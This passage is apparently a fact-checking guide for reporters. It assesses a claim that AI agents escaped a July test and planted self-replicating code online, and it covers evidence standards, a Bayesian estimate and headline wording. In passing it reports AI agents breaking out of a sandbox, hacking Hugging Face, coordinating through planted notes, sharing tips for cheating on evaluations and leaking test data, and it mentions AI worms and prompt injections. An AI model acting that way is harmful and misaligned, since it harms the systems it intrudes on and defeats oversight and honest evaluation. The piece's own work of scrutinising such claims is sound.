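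The slowdown has a documented explanation. The Jerusalem Post reported in late August, several weeks before Yang's interview, that OpenAI would slow its development of models while it overhauled its research and training systems, because the Hugging Face hack had surprised its officials. OpenAI said it used a pause in training to strengthen its security and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown in a September essay and also cited the July hack. So the hack did contribute to the slowdown. Company chiefs may also have had private reasons, but a reporter would need a document or a second witness to say that self-replicating code was one of them.

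The table also includes the statement that the conversation with the laboratory chief took place. "Unconfirmed" means one person has vouched for a statement and nobody else has corroborated it. "Unsupported" means there is no evidence apart from the claim itself.

| Statement | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory chief told Yang this | The chief's name, or the chief's own account | Unconfirmed |
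| Agents reached the internet in July | Nothing essential | Confirmed |
| They left material there | A full list, and whether any of it is still online | Confirmed |
| The material copies itself | A sample, or an analyst who has examined one | Unsupported |
| It is widespread | Counts of infected machines on several dates | Unsupported |
| The internet is unusable for testing | An evaluator who stopped testing online because of such code | Unsupported |
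| This is why AI chiefs backed a slowdown | A document or second witness | Unsupported, though the July intrusion was a stated reason |

### What a widespread program would leave behind

A program that has copied itself all over the internet exists in a great many places, and anyone who finds a single copy can expose it. The makers of Stuxnet wanted secrecy, but analysts still found and traced their worm. A reporter can look for four kinds of trace:

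- **Samples.** Security companies collect suspicious files and share digital fingerprints of them, so analysts at different companies can tell whether they have found the same program.
- **Security advisories.** Government cyber agencies and software makers publish warnings that describe a program, the flaw it uses and how to remove it.
- **Traffic.** A spreading program has to contact new machines. People who run large networks or decoy servers would see the same kind of attempt arriving from many addresses. If the program carried a large language model, the experts in Live Science would expect the transfers themselves to attract attention.
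- **Infected owners.** Some would notice slow or broken machines, and others would hear from their internet provider that their computer was attacking strangers.

Neither company mentioned such a program in its account of the July intrusion. Hugging Face checked the software packages it publishes, found them clean, and advised its users to replace their access keys and look for unusual activity on their accounts. A company that knew a self-copying program was loose would probably have told its users to look for that too. But Hugging Face published its advice on 16 July, and the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July, so neither can rule out something that agents planted later.

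Coverage from the following month also counts against the claim. On 13 October, International Business Times' *AI Could Soon Copy Itself Onto Smart TVs or Fridges* (2026) noted that researchers had not demonstrated a fully rogue AI system spreading through real devices. The same day, International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026) said that AI worms could arrive soon and that current systems were unreliable. Both articles are about AI that spreads, and Yang's words could also describe an ordinary worm that an AI released. Still, if such a worm had been all over the internet for three months, it would have been the obvious example to mention.

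Even with all of this, a reporter should search the advisories and malware collections directly, or ask an analyst to, before writing that the code left no trace.

Finding no reports of a worm doesn't rule one out. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them, and Stuxnet spread for about a year before anyone identified it. A quiet worm could go unnoticed for months, but people would notice one that had made the internet unusable for AI laboratories.

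If the "code" was really text that AI agents copy when they read it, malware scanners would probably miss it. But anyone who had a line of the text could use a search engine to look for the same odd passage on many unrelated pages.

### A rough calculation

We can use Bayes' rule to combine these clues and test the claim that the July agents left behind a self-replicating program that had reached at least several thousand machines by mid-September. The numbers below are guesses, but writing them down lets other people challenge them.

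- **Before Yang spoke, the odds were 1 to 200.** The agents had the skill and several days online. But worms on that scale are rare, and these agents wanted to pass a test, which a worm wouldn't have helped them do.
- **Yang's remark multiplies the odds by 10.** If the claim were true, there might be a 20% chance of somebody like Yang repeating it on television. If it were false, there might be a 2% chance of a garbled version of real events getting that far.
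- **The public silence multiplies them by 0.1.** If the claim were true, there might be a 10% chance that the companies' reports and the later news coverage would all fail to mention the program. If it were false, they would have nothing to mention.

Yang's remark raises the odds to 1 to 20, or about 5%. The silence brings them back to 1 to 200, or about 0.5%.

If an analyst then searches the advisories and malware collections and finds nothing, the odds should fall further, but perhaps only by half, to 1 to 400. The clues aren't independent, because most analysts would probably also have missed a worm that reporters had missed.

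Somebody more inclined to believe Yang might start at odds of 1:20 and allow a 30% chance of silence. Before the analyst's search, that gives a probability of about 13%, still far too low to print the claim as fact. One verified sample could overturn this. If it were 1,000 times more likely to turn up when the claim is true, it would move the odds from 1:200 to 5:1, a probability of 83%.

### What the laboratory chief may have meant

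The literal claim is unlikely to be true, but Yang didn't necessarily make it up. Several real events could have turned into it after one or two retellings. No source confirms that any of them did, so a reporter can ask Yang about them but can't print them as the explanation.

One possible source of the claim is a phrase in Hugging Face's announcement, "self-migrating command-and-control staged on public services". Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* quoted it to a general audience in July. Somebody who half-remembered it could easily say "self-replicating code all over the internet". But software can migrate from one place to another without increasing the number of copies, and a command-and-control channel doesn't have to spread by itself.

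The agents' messages did multiply, in a way. OpenAI says an agent would leave a note in an outside system, usually as a reminder to itself. Other agents found the note, realised they could use the same place to communicate, and left notes of their own. A laboratory chief describing this to a politician might well have called it self-replicating. But the notes were not programs, and they would stop multiplying once agents stopped visiting.

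The phrase "unusable for testing models" best describes leaked test material. Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents used the German wiki to share tips on cheating on the tasks OpenAI was using to assess them. In July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If another model finds such material during a test, or learns from it in training, its score no longer measures what it can do unaided. AI researchers call this contamination, and they worried about it long before 2026. It spoils particular tests rather than the whole internet, though "polluted" would be a natural word for it.

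The laboratory chief may also have been talking about the self-replicating prompt injections that OpenAI disclosed nine days after the interview. Senior people at OpenAI could have known about them earlier, and someone describing them in conversation could easily leave out that the tools were simulated.

The chief may instead have said that the company no longer gives models open internet access during tests. OpenAI had announced in August that it was building more isolated sandboxes and restricting internet access. This would explain the word "unusable", and a remark about air-gapped testing if Yang made one, even if no self-replicating code was involved.

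Yang's claim could also have started as a forecast. Amodei wrote in his essay that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, possibly in six to twelve months, and warned that a network of bots linked by malware could do billions of dollars of damage. If a laboratory chief gave Yang a similar warning, changing "could" to "did" would have been enough to produce the claim. Amodei's timing also fits poorly with Yang's claim, since if Amodei had thought the code was already everywhere, saying so would have been a stronger argument for a slowdown than a prediction.

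A reporter who reaches Yang should therefore ask him for the chief's words, as exactly as he can remember them. The reporter should also ask whether the chief was describing code or messages, whether it copied itself or moved, and whether this had already happened.

### When the rebuttal goes too far

*Andrew Yang Says AI Has 'Polluted' the Internet With Self-Replicating Code* (Bolt, 2026) answers Yang in the rest of its headline: "That's Not How It Works." This reply is somewhat persuasive against the literal claim. Code on a web page or in a dataset does nothing until a computer runs it, and the internet isn't a single machine that can catch an infection. A model that reads a malicious program during a test isn't infected either, because reading doesn't change its weights.

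It is wrong as a general statement about AI and self-replicating code. Ordinary worms have spread across the internet since 1988, and an agent that can break into Hugging Face could probably release one. Guan and colleagues have built an AI-driven worm in the laboratory. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who wasn't directly involved, called the work a "wake-up call" in Scientific American. Planted text has also spread between AI assistants in tests.

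Yang's claim lacks evidence, so "there is no evidence that this happened" is a better reply than "that's not how it works." If somebody found a sample tomorrow, the first reply would still have been true when it was posted, while the second would have been false from the start.

Reporters may also answer Yang by quoting experts who were talking about something else. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the sandboxes' security was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne called the Hugging Face hack negligence. He sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, which makes his criticism more striking than a rival's would be. On PBS, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said the "gone rogue" headlines told the wrong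 story.

All three were arguing about who or what was to blame for July, and their arguments don't establish whether any code is spreading. An article that sets these quotations against Yang's claim gives the false impression that experts have examined and rejected it.

### Writing it up

A poor headline would be "Rogue AI has filled the internet with self-replicating code, lab boss reveals". It presents the claim as fact and cites a lab boss who has never spoken publicly. A better one is "No public evidence for Yang's claim that AI bots spread self-replicating code". It gives the verdict to the many people who will read only the headline, and it would be easy to update if a sample of the code appeared.

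The first paragraph could run like this:

Andrew Yang said on CNBC on 16 September that the head of an AI laboratory, whom he did not name, had told him that escaped bots had spread self-replicating code across the internet. Nobody else has confirmed that conversation. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents got out of a test in July, broke into the company Hugging Face and left files on public services. There is no public evidence that any of those files copy themselves, that self-replicating code of this kind is widespread, or that it has stopped laboratories from testing models. (Name), a malware analyst at (organisation), searched for a matching program and found none.

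The last sentence can't be included until an analyst has done the search. Without that search, "no public evidence" means only that the reporter hasn't seen any.

"Said" is nearly always the right verb. "Revealed", "admitted", "exposed" and "confirmed" all present the statement as true. Comic Sands used "alleges" in its headline but "reveals" in the browser-tab title, so the same article presented the claim both as unproven and as fact. Scientific American wrote that OpenAI "admits its agent went rogue", but OpenAI did not use that phrase.

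Unlike "left", "planted" suggests that the agents meant the code to stay and do something, so a careful article uses "planted" only when quoting Yang. The word "targeted", in Harrison Dupré's headline about the wiki, makes it sound as if the agents attacked the site, which they used as a noticeboard. Adding "may have" to a strong verb doesn't solve the problem. Yang said flatly that the bots had planted the code, and writing that they "may have" done so hides how certain he sounded.

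Whether to publish depends partly on how many people have already seen the claim. Yang is well known and made the claim on national television, so an article is worth running as soon as the reporter has watched the full interview, read the two companies' reports, and asked Yang and the main laboratories for comment. If the same claim came from an anonymous account with a few hundred readers, an article would mostly spread it, and waiting would be wiser. A reporter should also wait if an analyst says a sample does exist, because checking it may take a few days and the owners of vulnerable machines may need that time to protect them before the details come out.

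An outlet that reported the code as fact should correct the headline, the text and its own social media posts, and say what was wrong. If it silently deletes the article, screenshots will still circulate and readers will have no correction to compare them with. An article that called the claim unsupported may also need updating. According to The Jerusalem Post, a coalition of US states wrote to OpenAI in August to demand transparency about the July incident. New documents could still emerge, so the verdict should be dated both in the text and at the top of the page.
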